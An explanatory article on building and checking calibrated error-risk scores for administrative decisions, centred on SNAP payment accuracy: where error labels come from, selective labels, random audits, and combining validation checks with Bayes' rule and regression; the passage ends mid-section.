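# Calibrated error-risk scores for automated administrative decisions

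## What is an error-risk score for an administrative decision?

An error-risk score is an estimate of the chance that a particular decision by a public body is wrong. Agencies that decide large numbers of benefit, tax or permit cases use these scores to choose which decisions staff should check again, since they don't have enough staff to check them all.

Suppose a household of four applies for food assistance in an American state and reports wages of $1,400 a month. The state's eligibility system calculates a benefit from that figure, then checks it against employers' wage reports, which show $1,900. The family may have left out a second job, or that job may have ended in March and the employers' data may be a quarter old, in which case the form is right. The state can issue the benefit at once and accept some chance that the amount is wrong, or it can make the family wait until a person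 has looked into the difference.

The award of the benefit is an *administrative decision*, a public body's ruling on one person's or household's case. The comparison with the employers' data is a *validation check*, a test that an agency runs on a case before or after deciding it. Here the check found a $500 gap. Some gaps are harmless, so the state needs to know how often past awards with a similar gap were wrong. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10 percent of all the state's awards are wrong, but 30 percent of past awards with a wage gap of this size were wrong. The 10 percent is the *base rate*, the best available guess before the state knows anything about the individual case. The 30 percent is a reasonable first *risk score* for this household's award. A decision goes to a person if its score is at or above the state's *review threshold*. The state would hold this benefit if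 the threshold were 25 percent and pay it if the threshold were 40 percent.

All this depends on about 30 percent of decisions in cases like this one being wrong. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual error rate among the decisions that receive it. Of 200 decisions with a score of 10 percent, about 20 should turn out wrong, and if 40 do, the score is half what it should be. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 10 percent of all its decisions are wrong, an agency could give every decision a score of 10 percent and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help it choose which to review first.

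To see how well a tool separates wrong decisions from correct ones, an agency needs other measures. Beckerman-Hsu, Baier and Thorn (2025), in *Stopping Payment Errors Before They Happen*, a guide from the research firm Westat for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), work through a made-up tool and 100 cases:

| | Decision wrong | Decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 8 | 4 |
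| Not flagged | 42 | 46 |

Half of these decisions are wrong, so the base rate is 50 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the tool flags, here 8 of 50, or 16 percent. *Specificity* is the share of correct decisions that it leaves unflagged, here 46 of 50, or 92 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, here 8 of 12, or about two-thirds. A supervisor who reviewed only the flagged decisions would probably think well of the tool, because most of them are wrong, but she would not see the 42 wrong decisions that it left unflagged.

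Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 16 of the wrong ones and 72 of the 900 correct ones, so precision drops to 18 percent. A tool that looks efficient in an office with many errors can therefore waste most of its reviewers' time in an office with few.

### SNAP and the price of an error

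The best documented use of such tools is in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many Americans call food stamps. More than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). The states run the programme under federal rules. *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025) describes how an eligibility worker interviews the household, checks its documents, and determines whether it qualifies and for how much. This normally happens within 30 days, or within seven for households that qualify for expedited service. Households commonly have to recertify every 6, 12 or 24 months, so the state decides the same case repeatedly. After the worker's determination, staff can do a second check, called a *pre-authorization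 review*, before the benefit goes out. Supervisors in Kansas said that a full review of one case can take up to an hour.

The official measure of accuracy is the *payment error rate* (PER): overpaid plus underpaid dollars as a percentage of all benefits issued, which USDA and the states estimate by re-examining a random sample of cases. Because the PER counts dollars, it is not the base rate of wrong decisions. If 100 households each receive $300, and five of them get $60 too much and five get $60 too little, then 10 percent of the decisions are wrong, but the errors total $600 out of $30,000, a PER of 2 percent. The PER also leaves out families whom a state wrongly turned away, who are counted in a separate rate, so a state can improve its PER while still turning away eligible families.

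USDA (2026) put the national PER for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 percent, slightly down from 10.93 percent the year before. Until recently, a state with a rate that high faced a corrective action plan and, if its rate stayed high, possible penalties. The federal government had always paid for the benefits in full, but in July 2025 Congress passed H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which makes states with higher PERs pay a share. From October 2027, a state with a PER of 6 to 8 percent will pay 5 percent of its benefit costs, a state between 8 and 10 percent will pay 10 percent, and a state above 10 percent will pay 15 percent. For that first year, a state may use its fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026 rate, whichever is lower. Only nine states were below 6 percent in fiscal 2025. However, KCUR's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026) reports that states above 13.32 percent don't start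 paying until fiscal 2029 or 2030.

A small rise in the PER can sharply increase what a state owes if it moves the state into a higher bracket. For a state that issues $1 billion a year in benefits, a rise from 5.9 to 6.1 percent means $2 million more in wrong payments and a bill of $50 million. Because the PER is estimated from a sample, a state can also change brackets by chance. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' costs will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone.

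At the start of December 2026, Congress had not delayed the cost share due to begin in October 2027, but it still might. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved a farm bill on September 16 that would delay it by one year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, wants at least two, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). The House committee's chairman has signalled that he is open to two years, according to Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, an opinion piece against any delay. Meanwhile, states have been spending money on accuracy. Indiana funded 65 positions for a central team that does pre-authorization reviews and added alerts for common errors to its eligibility system. It reports a preliminary PER of 6.06 percent for fiscal 2026, down from 9.77 percent, but USDA has not yet verified that figure, and nobody can say how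 much of the fall is due to the reviews.

### Wrong decisions and dishonest people

An error-risk score estimates the chance that a decision is wrong, but it is easy to confuse with a score for the chance that a person is cheating. The politics of SNAP adds to the confusion. USDA (2025) stated that the program's payment error rate (PER) is not a measure of fraud, yet a year later the administration described payment errors as fraud, waste and abuse. Anti-hunger advocates called that description misleading in CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

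Underpayments show most clearly how an error-risk score differs from a fraud score. If a family receives $60 too little because a worker mistyped its rent, the decision is wrong, but the family has cheated nobody. A good error-risk score should rate that decision as high risk, while a good fraud score should not flag the family. Fraud also involves intent, which recalculating a benefit cannot establish.

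The agency's next step also differs. In the process that Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues describe, a supervisor rechecks the flagged award before any money goes out. If the draft award was too low, the household gets more. If it was too high, the household gets less but avoids the debt that the state would have claimed had the mistake been found later. A household whose award was right may never learn of the review, provided that it causes no delay and requires no extra paperwork.

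Agencies use fraud scores to decide whom to investigate, as Oregon's state auditors do when they apply predictive models to SNAP transaction patterns to select retailers and recipients. A false alarm from a fraud score can do far more harm than one from an error-risk score. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, according to Blake's *Newsweek* article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. An agency that treats a high error-risk score as a sign of dishonesty risks making similar false accusations, because most payment errors are unintentional.

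### Rankings and probabilities

Some tools rank cases without assigning them probabilities. Connecticut's Case Review List is a weekly spreadsheet of newly certified and recertified SNAP cases, from which each supervisor must review 20 a month. The state suggests starting with category A (benefits of $400 a month or more), then category B ($200 to $399), then category C (less than $200). Even the ranking may have little to do with the chance of an error. Five of the six states that Thorn and colleagues studied closely used the benefit amount to select cases. Some staff explained that they did this because an error on a large benefit raises the payment error rate (PER) more, not because large benefits are more often wrong.

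For a supervisor with a fixed quota, an order may be all she needs. The trouble starts when somebody asks about the cases she didn't open. Suppose an office drafts 1,000 awards in a week and has time to review the 100 at the top of the list. From the ranking alone, nobody can work out how many errors went out among the other 900. If those 900 have calibrated scores that average 3 percent, the expected number is 27. If the scores average 12 percent, it is 108. The order of the cases could be identical in both situations, and so could the 100 files on the supervisors' desks. In general, if p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the calibrated scores of the n decisions that nobody reviews, then

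expected errors that pass unreviewed = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The sum is still valid when errors come in clusters, as they might if one worker is badly trained. A director needs it to judge whether 100 reviews a week are enough, or whether a second team of reviewers would be worth the cost.

A flag or a category can be given a probability of error after the fact, once someone has counted the errors in each group. In the guide's 100 cases, 67 percent of the flagged decisions were wrong, as were 48 percent of the unflagged ones (42 of 88). The yes/no flag is therefore a crude score with two possible values, and they are close enough to be a little alarming. But four of the six agencies in the case studies didn't record what reviewers found, even in the flagged cases.

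### From checklists to machine learning

Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues describe three kinds of output an agency can get from a tool. The simplest is a yes/no flag. A probability is more flexible: an agency might review every case with at least a 50 percent chance of error, and raise the threshold to 70 percent if that produces too many cases. The third is an estimate of the dollars at stake, which can reverse the order of two cases ranked by probability. A 60 percent chance of a $20 error amounts to $12 on average, while a 15 percent chance of a $300 error amounts to $45.

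In practice, most tools have been much simpler than the term "risk score" suggests. Kansas uses a Microsoft Word checklist, which workers follow to request a second review when a household has three or four people, a benefit above $600 a month, and more than $400 a month in earnings or child support. These criteria set a threshold for review even though the checklist produces no score. In 2022, after staff complained that the checklist flagged too many cases, the state raised the benefit criterion from $400 to $600. Rhode Island has programmed its criteria into its eligibility system, which puts the benefit on hold and sends the case to a supervisor if the case has any one of six features, such as self-employment income or a household of five or more.

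Thorn and colleagues surveyed the SNAP agencies about whether they used tools to sort applications, recertifications or current cases by risk of payment error. A tool counted even if it sorted cases only into high and low risk, as long as the sorting could change how the agency treated the case. Of the 44 agencies that responded, 15 were using a tool, three had stopped using theirs, one had built a tool but not yet used it, and 25 had never had one. Nearly half of those 25 said they weren't familiar with such tools.

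Eight of the 15 users described their tool as written instructions or a checklist, and six had programmed one into their eligibility system or another database. Seven had used descriptive statistics to develop their tool, and only one had used machine learning, in which a computer calculates from past cases how much weight to give each feature. Two had done no data analysis to develop theirs, and three didn't know whether their agency had done any.

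Those counts are already old. USDA's *Understanding Risk Assessment in SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that the survey ran from July to November 2024. It closed months before H.R. 1 gave states a financial reason to look for errors. Nevada has since spent about $1 million on a commercial system that gives potential errors a risk score, so that workers can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects to have it fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) found the same trend across safety-net programmes, and reported advocates' warnings that there is little evidence of safeguards.

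Michigan's new assistant, MiCARA, combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for errors before a worker approves a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

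## Where do the records of past errors come from?

A state can say that 30 percent of its past awards with a wage gap were wrong only if somebody rechecked them. The finding on each checked decision, wrong or correct, is its *label*. Most labels are by-products of other work. Developers use labels both to build a score and to test it, so they need to know how the agency got them and which errors were never labeled.

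| Source of labels | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random quality control review | Any kind, roughly in proportion to how common it is | Rare kinds, because the sample is small |
| Targeted review | Errors in the kinds of case that staff already suspect | Errors in cases that look ordinary |
| Appeals and reversals | Refusals and underpayments that somebody contests | Overpayments, and errors against people who don't appeal |
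| Complaints | Mistakes that the household can see, such as a missing payment | Mistakes that the household can't see or has no reason to report |
| Later corrections | Errors that come to light at recertification or in newer wage data | Errors in cases that close first |

Staff also often can't tell from a later correction whether the first decision was wrong or the household's circumstances changed afterwards. Only the random review regularly covers decisions that nobody had reason to doubt.

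### How SNAP checks its decisions

Every month, each state draws a random sample of the households that receive SNAP, and state auditors carry out a *quality control (QC) review* of each one. This review is far more thorough than an ordinary second check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. They then work out what the household should have received and compare it with what the state issued. If the family of four that reported $1,400 in wages really earned $1,900, the correct benefit might be $120 lower, and the auditor would record the difference as an overpayment.

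NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, makes a household ineligible if it refuses to cooperate with the review, including the interview. A state also needs a corrective action plan if it completes fewer than 98 percent of its required reviews. These rules help keep difficult cases in the sample, which would no longer be random without them.

States review about 50,000 cases a year in total, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. The average state agency reviews fewer than 1,000, so if 10 percent of its awards are wrong, it gets fewer than 100 examples of an error each year. Federal reviewers then redo about half of the 50,000 reviews. USDA combines the two sets of findings by regression, using the cases reviewed twice to adjust the results for the rest. If federal reviewers tend to find more errors than the state found in the same files, the state's official error rate goes up.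 USDA publishes the rates each June. States must correct the errors they find by repaying households that received too little and recovering overpayments.

The separate error rate for denied and closed cases comes from a sample of its own.

Unemployment insurance has a similar system called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. States sample paid weeks of benefits and denied claims, and investigators check the facts with claimants and employers before deciding what was due. That decision often depends on facts that no wage database holds, such as why a job ended or whether the claimant looked for work that week. The labels for an unemployment score therefore depend even more on interviews than the labels for a SNAP score do.

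### What counts as an error

SNAP ignores small errors when it calculates the payment error rate (PER). In fiscal 2024 the tolerance was $56 a month, and any larger error counted in full. USDA lists the tolerance at $5 until 1999, $50 in 2013, $37 in 2014 and $58 in 2026. A $45 overpayment counted as an error in fiscal 2021, when the tolerance was $39, but not in fiscal 2022, when it was $48. When several years of QC records are pooled, applying the highest tolerance to all of them keeps a change in the rule from looking like a change in accuracy.

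Timing also affects the label. An auditor may review a case months after the eligibility worker did, with documents the worker never had. *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, published by the association of state human services agencies (APHSA), points out that a case can be correct at certification and still turn out to contain an error. The association has an interest in making its members' errors look excusable, but the distinction matters for a score. Suppose a household doesn't mention a second job and the auditor discovers it in May. The award was wrong, but a supervisor who reread the file in January would have found nothing wrong with it.

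QC records contain two codes that help separate such cases. The "element of variance" gives the part of the case where the error arose, and the "primary cause of variance" gives the reason. If a worker mistypes a household's wages, Chohlas-Wood explains, the element is "wages and salaries" and the cause is a data entry or coding error. If the worker overlooks housing costs that the household did report, the element could be the shelter deduction and the cause could be that the agency disregarded reported information. An agency can use these codes to count the errors that a second reader of the file could have caught.

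The public version of USDA's records leaves out households that turned out to be ineligible, for whom the entire benefit was an error. An outside developer who uses only these records therefore has no examples of such errors. The state error rates that Chohlas-Wood calculated from the public records were generally a few percentage points below the official ones.

### Appeals

A successful appeal can serve as an error label because an official with authority over the case has ruled against the first decision, but people rarely appeal against being paid too much. In fiscal 2014, overpayments made up 2.96 of the 3.66 percentage points in SNAP's national error rate, or about four-fifths, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). A score trained on appeals would have almost no examples of these overpayments.

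People who received too little, or nothing, appeal only if they suspect a mistake and feel able to go through the process. Suppose two offices each wrongly refuse 100 people. If 50 appeal in one office and 10 in the other, the first will have about five times as many reversals, perhaps only because there is a legal aid clinic nearby.

The result also depends on who hears the appeal. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined appeals over disability benefits from 2007 to 2015. It estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between judges. Claimants with a lawyer or other representative won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Part of that difference may be because lawyers choose strong claims, but an agency can't assume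 that all of it is.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. Disability claimants may submit new evidence at the hearing, so the judge may be ruling on a different file. *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award* (Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004) cites figures from the 1990s in which judges allowed 77 percent of claims on appeal, compared with 30 percent at the initial stage. Some of the overturned refusals were plain errors, and others were reasonable rulings on incomplete documents. An agency can therefore learn from appeals what kinds of mistake it makes, but not how common they are.

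### Selective labels

An agency that reviews only suspicious cases learns the correct answer only for suspicious cases. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. In the standard example, a judge refuses bail, so nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, which makes it hard to evaluate a predictive model against them.

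A benefits agency is in a better position than a court because it can go back and check some of the decisions it didn't review at first. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, reviews the 1,000 with the highest risk scores and finds 300 errors. It then knows the score's precision (30 percent) but not how many errors are among the other 9,000. To find out, it does a *random audit*. It picks 200 of the 9,000 at random, reviews them just as carefully and finds 10 errors.

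Each audited case stands for 9,000 ÷ 200 = 45 decisions, so the 10 errors stand for about 450. The agency can now estimate what it could not see before:

- Total errors: 300 + 450 = 750
- True error rate: 750 ÷ 10,000 = 7.5 percent
- Sensitivity, or the share of errors that the score caught: 300 ÷ 750 = 40 percent

It would be a bad mistake to pool the two sets of reviews. That gives 310 errors in 1,200 cases, or 26 percent, more than three times the true rate. The general rule is to divide each error found by the chance that its case had of being reviewed:

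estimated total errors = Σ (1 ÷ pᵢ), summed over the errors found

where pᵢ is the chance of review for case i. The riskiest 1,000 were certain to be reviewed, so each of their errors counts once. The audited cases had a chance of 1 in 45, so each of their errors counts 45 times.

Ten errors give only a rough estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for missed errors runs from about 220 to 810, which puts the score's sensitivity between 27 and 58 percent. An audit four times as large would roughly halve the width of the interval for missed errors. Even the small audit is enough to rule out any claim that the score catches a large majority of errors.

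Agencies need extra reviews to learn about any kind of case that nobody ever reviews. They often hope to avoid these reviews by reweighting the cases they already have to resemble the full caseload, but no weight can make up for a missing example. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are normal, since people never select the cases they find obvious. If supervisors always pass over pensioners with a fixed income, the records contain no evidence about errors in those pensioners' awards.

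Reweighting also fails if reviewers choose cases for reasons not recorded in the database. A supervisor might open a file because the applicant sounded confused on the phone. Among households with identical data, the ones she picked may then contain more errors than the ones she left, and a score trained on her picks will be too high for the others. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. For some measures of a model's performance, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can derive only a range of possible values from such data. To get a single value, an analyst has to assume that selection depended only on recorded facts.

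Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial way around this problem, called contraction, which uses differences between decision makers. In a benefits office, for example, two supervisors might receive cases at random, with one reviewing half of hers and the other a fifth. An analyst then uses the score to pick a fifth of the first supervisor's caseload from the cases she reviewed, and compares the errors in those cases with the errors the second supervisor found. This shows whether using the score finds errors better than the second supervisor's choices do, even if both supervisors act on unrecorded hunches. But it can't count the errors in files that neither supervisor opened, so the agency still needs the random audit.

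### Targeted and random audits at the IRS

Most random audits spend effort checking decisions that were correct. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run random audits separately from its ordinary, targeted ones. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and it uses the results to train the model that helps choose the targeted audits. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both the random and the targeted ones.

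The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose outcomes they already knew. In each simulated year, an algorithm could pick 600 returns out of more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, as the IRS would, and had to estimate the average under-reporting across all the returns. They repeated this on 20 subsamples.

| How the algorithm picked returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits with no change |
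|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and the spread is how much they varied between subsamples (their standard deviation). A "no change" audit is one that recovered less than $200.

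Auditing the returns with the highest predicted amounts recovered the most money but gave an estimate that was off by 16 percent on average. Picking a tenth of the returns at random cut that bias by more than half and reduced the recovered tax by only about 5 percent. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts the returns into groups by predicted amount. It picks a group at random, with higher odds for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random from that group. Every return has some chance of being audited, and the IRS would know that chance, so it could divide by it, as in the benefits example, to get an estimate that is right on average.

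An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a given year. Combining bias and spread (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical miss of about 10 percent for the version with a random tenth, and 31 percent for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. Their argument has merit, because misses in both directions tend to cancel out over the years while a bias doesn't, and an agency may not discover the bias unless it has a random sample to compare. But a spread of 31 percent is hard to accept for an agency that has to report one year's error rate. Giving up about $1 million of the recovered tax could reduce the spread to 24.5 percent.

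The simulation is simpler than real life in one respect, because all its labels came from the same exhaustive kind of audit, whereas the IRS's targeted audits look only at specific issues. A benefits agency that mixes quick targeted checks with thorough random ones will find more errors per wrong decision in the random group, simply because the reviewers looked harder.

### Disputed and distorted labels

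Even a random sample produces bad labels if the reviewers get the answers wrong. In disability benefits, the measured error rate can depend heavily on who checks the decisions. Benitez-Silva and colleagues describe an internal audit in which the Social Security Administration concluded that about 21 percent of its awards and 22 percent of its denials were wrong. In a study published in 1969, teams of five experts visited 2,454 applicants without knowing what the agency had decided. They disagreed with 19 percent of the awards and 48 percent of the denials, or 30 percent of the decisions overall. Benitez-Silva and colleagues compared decisions from the 1990s with applicants' own reports, in a confidential survey, of their ability to work, and estimated that 20 percent of awards and 60 percent of denials were wrong.

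The three checks produced similar results for awards but very different results for denials. The samples differ, and applicants may exaggerate their disabilities even when their answers are confidential. Still, the agency's check of its own decisions found the fewest wrongful denials.

SNAP awards should be easier to check, since they follow from arithmetic. But somebody has to decide which pay cheques go into the arithmetic, and for years many states made that choice with one eye on the result. In USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), auditors examined eight states and found that all of them had used private consultants, committees or both to make errors disappear from their QC findings. (FNS is the Food and Nutrition Service, the part of USDA that oversees SNAP.)

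The consultants taught reviewers who found an error to keep looking until they had exhausted every way to call the case correct. A reviewer might ask for extra pay cheques in the hope that they would change the average income, or help the household remember medical costs it had never reported. In one case, a committee that included a consultant reduced a $164 overpayment to $84 by averaging child support over a longer period and looking for unreported childcare costs. Reviewers did not give this extra scrutiny to cases that looked correct at first.

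Rechecking only the awards marked as errors biases the count, even if every individual correction is honest. Suppose 10 of 100 awards are wrong. A reviewer spots eight of them, misses two, and wrongly marks two correct awards as errors, so her mistakes cancel out and she reports 10 errors. If her supervisor rechecks only those 10 and clears the two false alarms, the state reports eight errors, and its error rate is a fifth too low.

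Reported error rates in seven of the states fell by an average of 55 percent between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 percent. FNS objected that the USDA Office of Inspector General had not considered other causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops. States probably hired consultants when their rates were unusually high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much. Documents from individual cases are stronger evidence than the averages, because they record reviewers removing particular errors by methods that FNS prohibited.

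The damage was bad enough that USDA published fiscal 2015 error rates for only 11 state agencies, as Thorn and colleagues report. The Justice Department later settled lawsuits with at least eight state agencies and a consultant under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. FNS issued new guidance in 2016. The records have another gap from June 2020 to June 2021, when Congress let states suspend QC reviews during the pandemic.

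Older QC records can therefore distort trends. The national PER almost tripled between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2025, but some of that rise may be errors that states would once have argued away. A score trained on the older records could also underestimate the error risk of households with fluctuating pay or unclaimed expenses, because consultants' methods worked best on those households.

The Inspector General blamed a conflict of interest, since state employees were measuring their own state's errors, and recommended that USDA consider having federal or independent reviewers do all the work. USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) proposed substantial changes to sampling and case review, but according to USDA's description of the process, states still review cases first. They also now have more money at stake. Four of the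 audited states shared bonuses of just over $15 million after their error rates fell, while under the new cost share a single state near the edge of a bracket could save more than that by reporting a slightly lower rate.

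## How do checks and past errors become one probability?

An agency that knows which of its past decisions were wrong can compare how often wrong and correct decisions failed each validation check. If wrong decisions failed a check much more often, a failure on a new case is good evidence of an error. If both failed it about equally often, the check is useless for scoring, even if it looks sensible. To build a score, the agency measures the difference in failure rates for each check and combines the results without counting the same evidence twice.

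### What each kind of check can find

Validation checks fall into five broad kinds.

| Kind of check | Example | What a failure may mean | What a pass can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and completeness | Is every required field filled in? | A typing mistake or a missing document | A complete answer that is false |
| Recalculation under the rules | Do the recorded wages, rent and household size produce the drafted benefit? | A misapplied rule or a programming mistake | Wrong wages, rent or household size |
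| Match with outside data | Do employers report the same wages? | Unreported income, or an outdated outside record | Cash income that no database holds |
| Agreement among documents | Do the pay stubs match the wages in the system? | A typing mistake, or a document that nobody used | A job that appears in none of the documents |
| Comparison with similar cases | Is the rent unusually high for this income? | Missing income, or an unusual but genuine household | An error in a household that looks ordinary |

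A failed recalculation is close to proof of an error, so staff should correct the award. Other failed checks are only clues. A household may report more rent than income because it left out a job, because a relative helps with the rent, or because a worker typed $1,900 instead of $900.

States must verify a household's gross income, usually from pay stubs, before certifying the household, and many also consult an outside income database, according to *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a federal page on payment accuracy. The two sources can disagree even when both are accurate, because they may cover different periods.

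Agencies also need to record the results of their checks properly. Virginia's system alerts the eligibility worker if a case lists expenses but no income, or if a new adult with no income joins the household. The worker must then correct the case or mark the alert as inapplicable and explain why. Staff told Thorn and colleagues that some workers just type "N/A" or "X" to get past the screen. If the state recorded those dismissed alerts as passes, it would underestimate how well the check finds errors. It should store the original alert separately from the worker's response. It also needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for checks that couldn't run.

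### Combining a check with the base rate

Suppose 8 percent of an office's decisions are wrong, and a wage check fails on 40 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 80 are wrong and 920 are correct. The check fails on 32 of the wrong ones and 46 of the correct ones. So if a decision fails the check, the chance that it is wrong is 32 in 78, or about 41 percent.

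Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the need to imagine 1,000 cases. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a decision is wrong divided by the chance that it is correct:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of wrong decisions that produce a given result, divided by the share of correct decisions that produce it. For a failed wage check:

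- Odds before: 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.087
- Likelihood ratio: 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8
- Odds after: 0.087 × 8 = 0.70
- Probability: 0.70 ÷ (1 + 0.70) = 41 percent

The check passes 60 percent of wrong decisions and 95 percent of correct ones, so the ratio for a pass is 0.63 and a pass lowers the risk from 8 to about 5 percent. A pass changes the risk much less than a failure does because the check misses most errors.

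The likelihood ratio for Kansas's checklist can be estimated from real cases. Thorn and colleagues applied the checklist to 959 audited cases from the year before the state introduced it. It would have flagged 13 of the 81 cases with a payment error (16 percent) and 44 of the 878 without one (5 percent), a ratio of 3.2. A flag would therefore have raised the chance of an error from 8 to 23 percent. The ratio is uncertain because only 13 cases with errors were flagged. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.7, which corresponds to a risk of 14 to 34 percent after a flag.

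### Why adding up failed checks misleads

Suppose the decision with the failed wage check also fails a second check, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two checks are independent, the agency can multiply the odds again: 0.70 × 3 = 2.1, or a 68 percent chance of an error. Independence here means that failing one check makes failing the other no more likely, both among wrong decisions and, separately, among correct ones.

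Checks often fail together for the same reason. If the second check uses the same employers' data as the first and fails whenever the first does, it adds no information, and the risk is still 41 percent. Most pairs of checks overlap only partly. The agency needs the second check's ratio among decisions that have already failed the first. Suppose that in this group the second check fails on 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 80 percent of the correct ones. Its ratio falls from 3 to 1.1, and the second failure raises the risk only from 41 to 44 percent.

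Checklists usually ignore how strongly each failed check predicts an error and whether the checks overlap. The simplest ones count the risky features of a case and send it for review if there are enough of them. Suppose an agency gives one point for each failed check. One award fails three checks with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, all because the same employer's report is out of date. It has three points, but its risk is only 21 percent, because the second and third failures repeat the first. Another award fails only the wage check, which has a ratio of 8. Its risk is 41 percent, but the agency would review it after the first award because it has only one point.

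Points can also misstate risk when two features matter only in combination. Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues give the example of a state where errors tend to occur in large households, but rarely in households with only unearned income, such as pensions. Being large should then raise a household's score only if someone in it has wages. An analyst who studies one feature at a time would miss this, so the guide suggests models that use many features at once.

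### Letting a model learn the overlap

Logistic regression is the usual starting point. It adds weights together, as a points system does, but it calculates them from past cases:

log odds of an error = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

x₁ is 1 if the case failed the first check and 0 if it passed, and the other x values are defined the same way. With the wage check alone, a is −2.90 and b₁ is 2.54. A case that passes has log odds of −2.90, or a probability of 5 percent, and a case that fails has log odds of −0.36, or a probability of 41 percent.

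The regression estimates all the weights together, so each weight reflects what its check adds to the others. If two checks always fail on the same cases, only the sum of their weights matters, and including both gives the same probabilities as including one. But the individual weights become meaningless, because the software can split the sum between the two checks in any way. Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026) summarises a March 2026 meeting where nearly 40 analysts from 15 states compared their methods. Participants advised removing redundant variables, such as several measures of the same income, depending on the type of model.

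If household size matters only when somebody has wages, logistic regression can capture this only if the developer adds a term for the combination. A decision tree can capture it without an added term because it divides cases by a series of yes/no questions. It might separate households with wages from those without, then split only the first group by size, and give each final group the error rate of the past cases in it.

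A single decision tree is crude, so developers often use *boosted* decision trees. The software builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the earlier trees' mistakes. It adds up their contributions as log odds and converts the total to a probability. This makes it hard to tell why a case received its score. With few past errors to learn from, the trees may also fit chance patterns that won't recur.

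Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues lean towards logistic regression or a single decision tree, because staff can understand them and more complicated methods don't always predict better. That seems right for a state that has only its own QC records, with perhaps 100 errors a year. Boosted trees make more sense with national data, or where a state can add thousands of its own case reviews. With any method, the agency still has to test the probabilities on cases the model has not seen.

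### Offices, case types and changing rules

Past error rates set the starting odds. If recertifications are wrong more often than new applications, or one office makes more mistakes than another, a case should start from its own group's error rate instead of the statewide rate. However, many groups are too small to give a reliable rate.

Suppose reviewers checked 10 of an office's cases and found three wrong. The office's observed error rate is 30 percent, compared with 8 percent for the state. But if 100 offices each had a true rate of exactly 8 percent and 10 reviewed cases, about four of them would show three or more errors by chance. An agency that used the 30 percent without adjusting it would assign a 77 percent risk of error to any of this office's cases that failed a wage check.

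*Smoothing* pulls the rates of small groups towards the overall rate. The agency acts as though it had already seen some number of cases from the office, with errors at the statewide rate:

smoothed rate = (errors found + m × overall rate) ÷ (cases reviewed + m)

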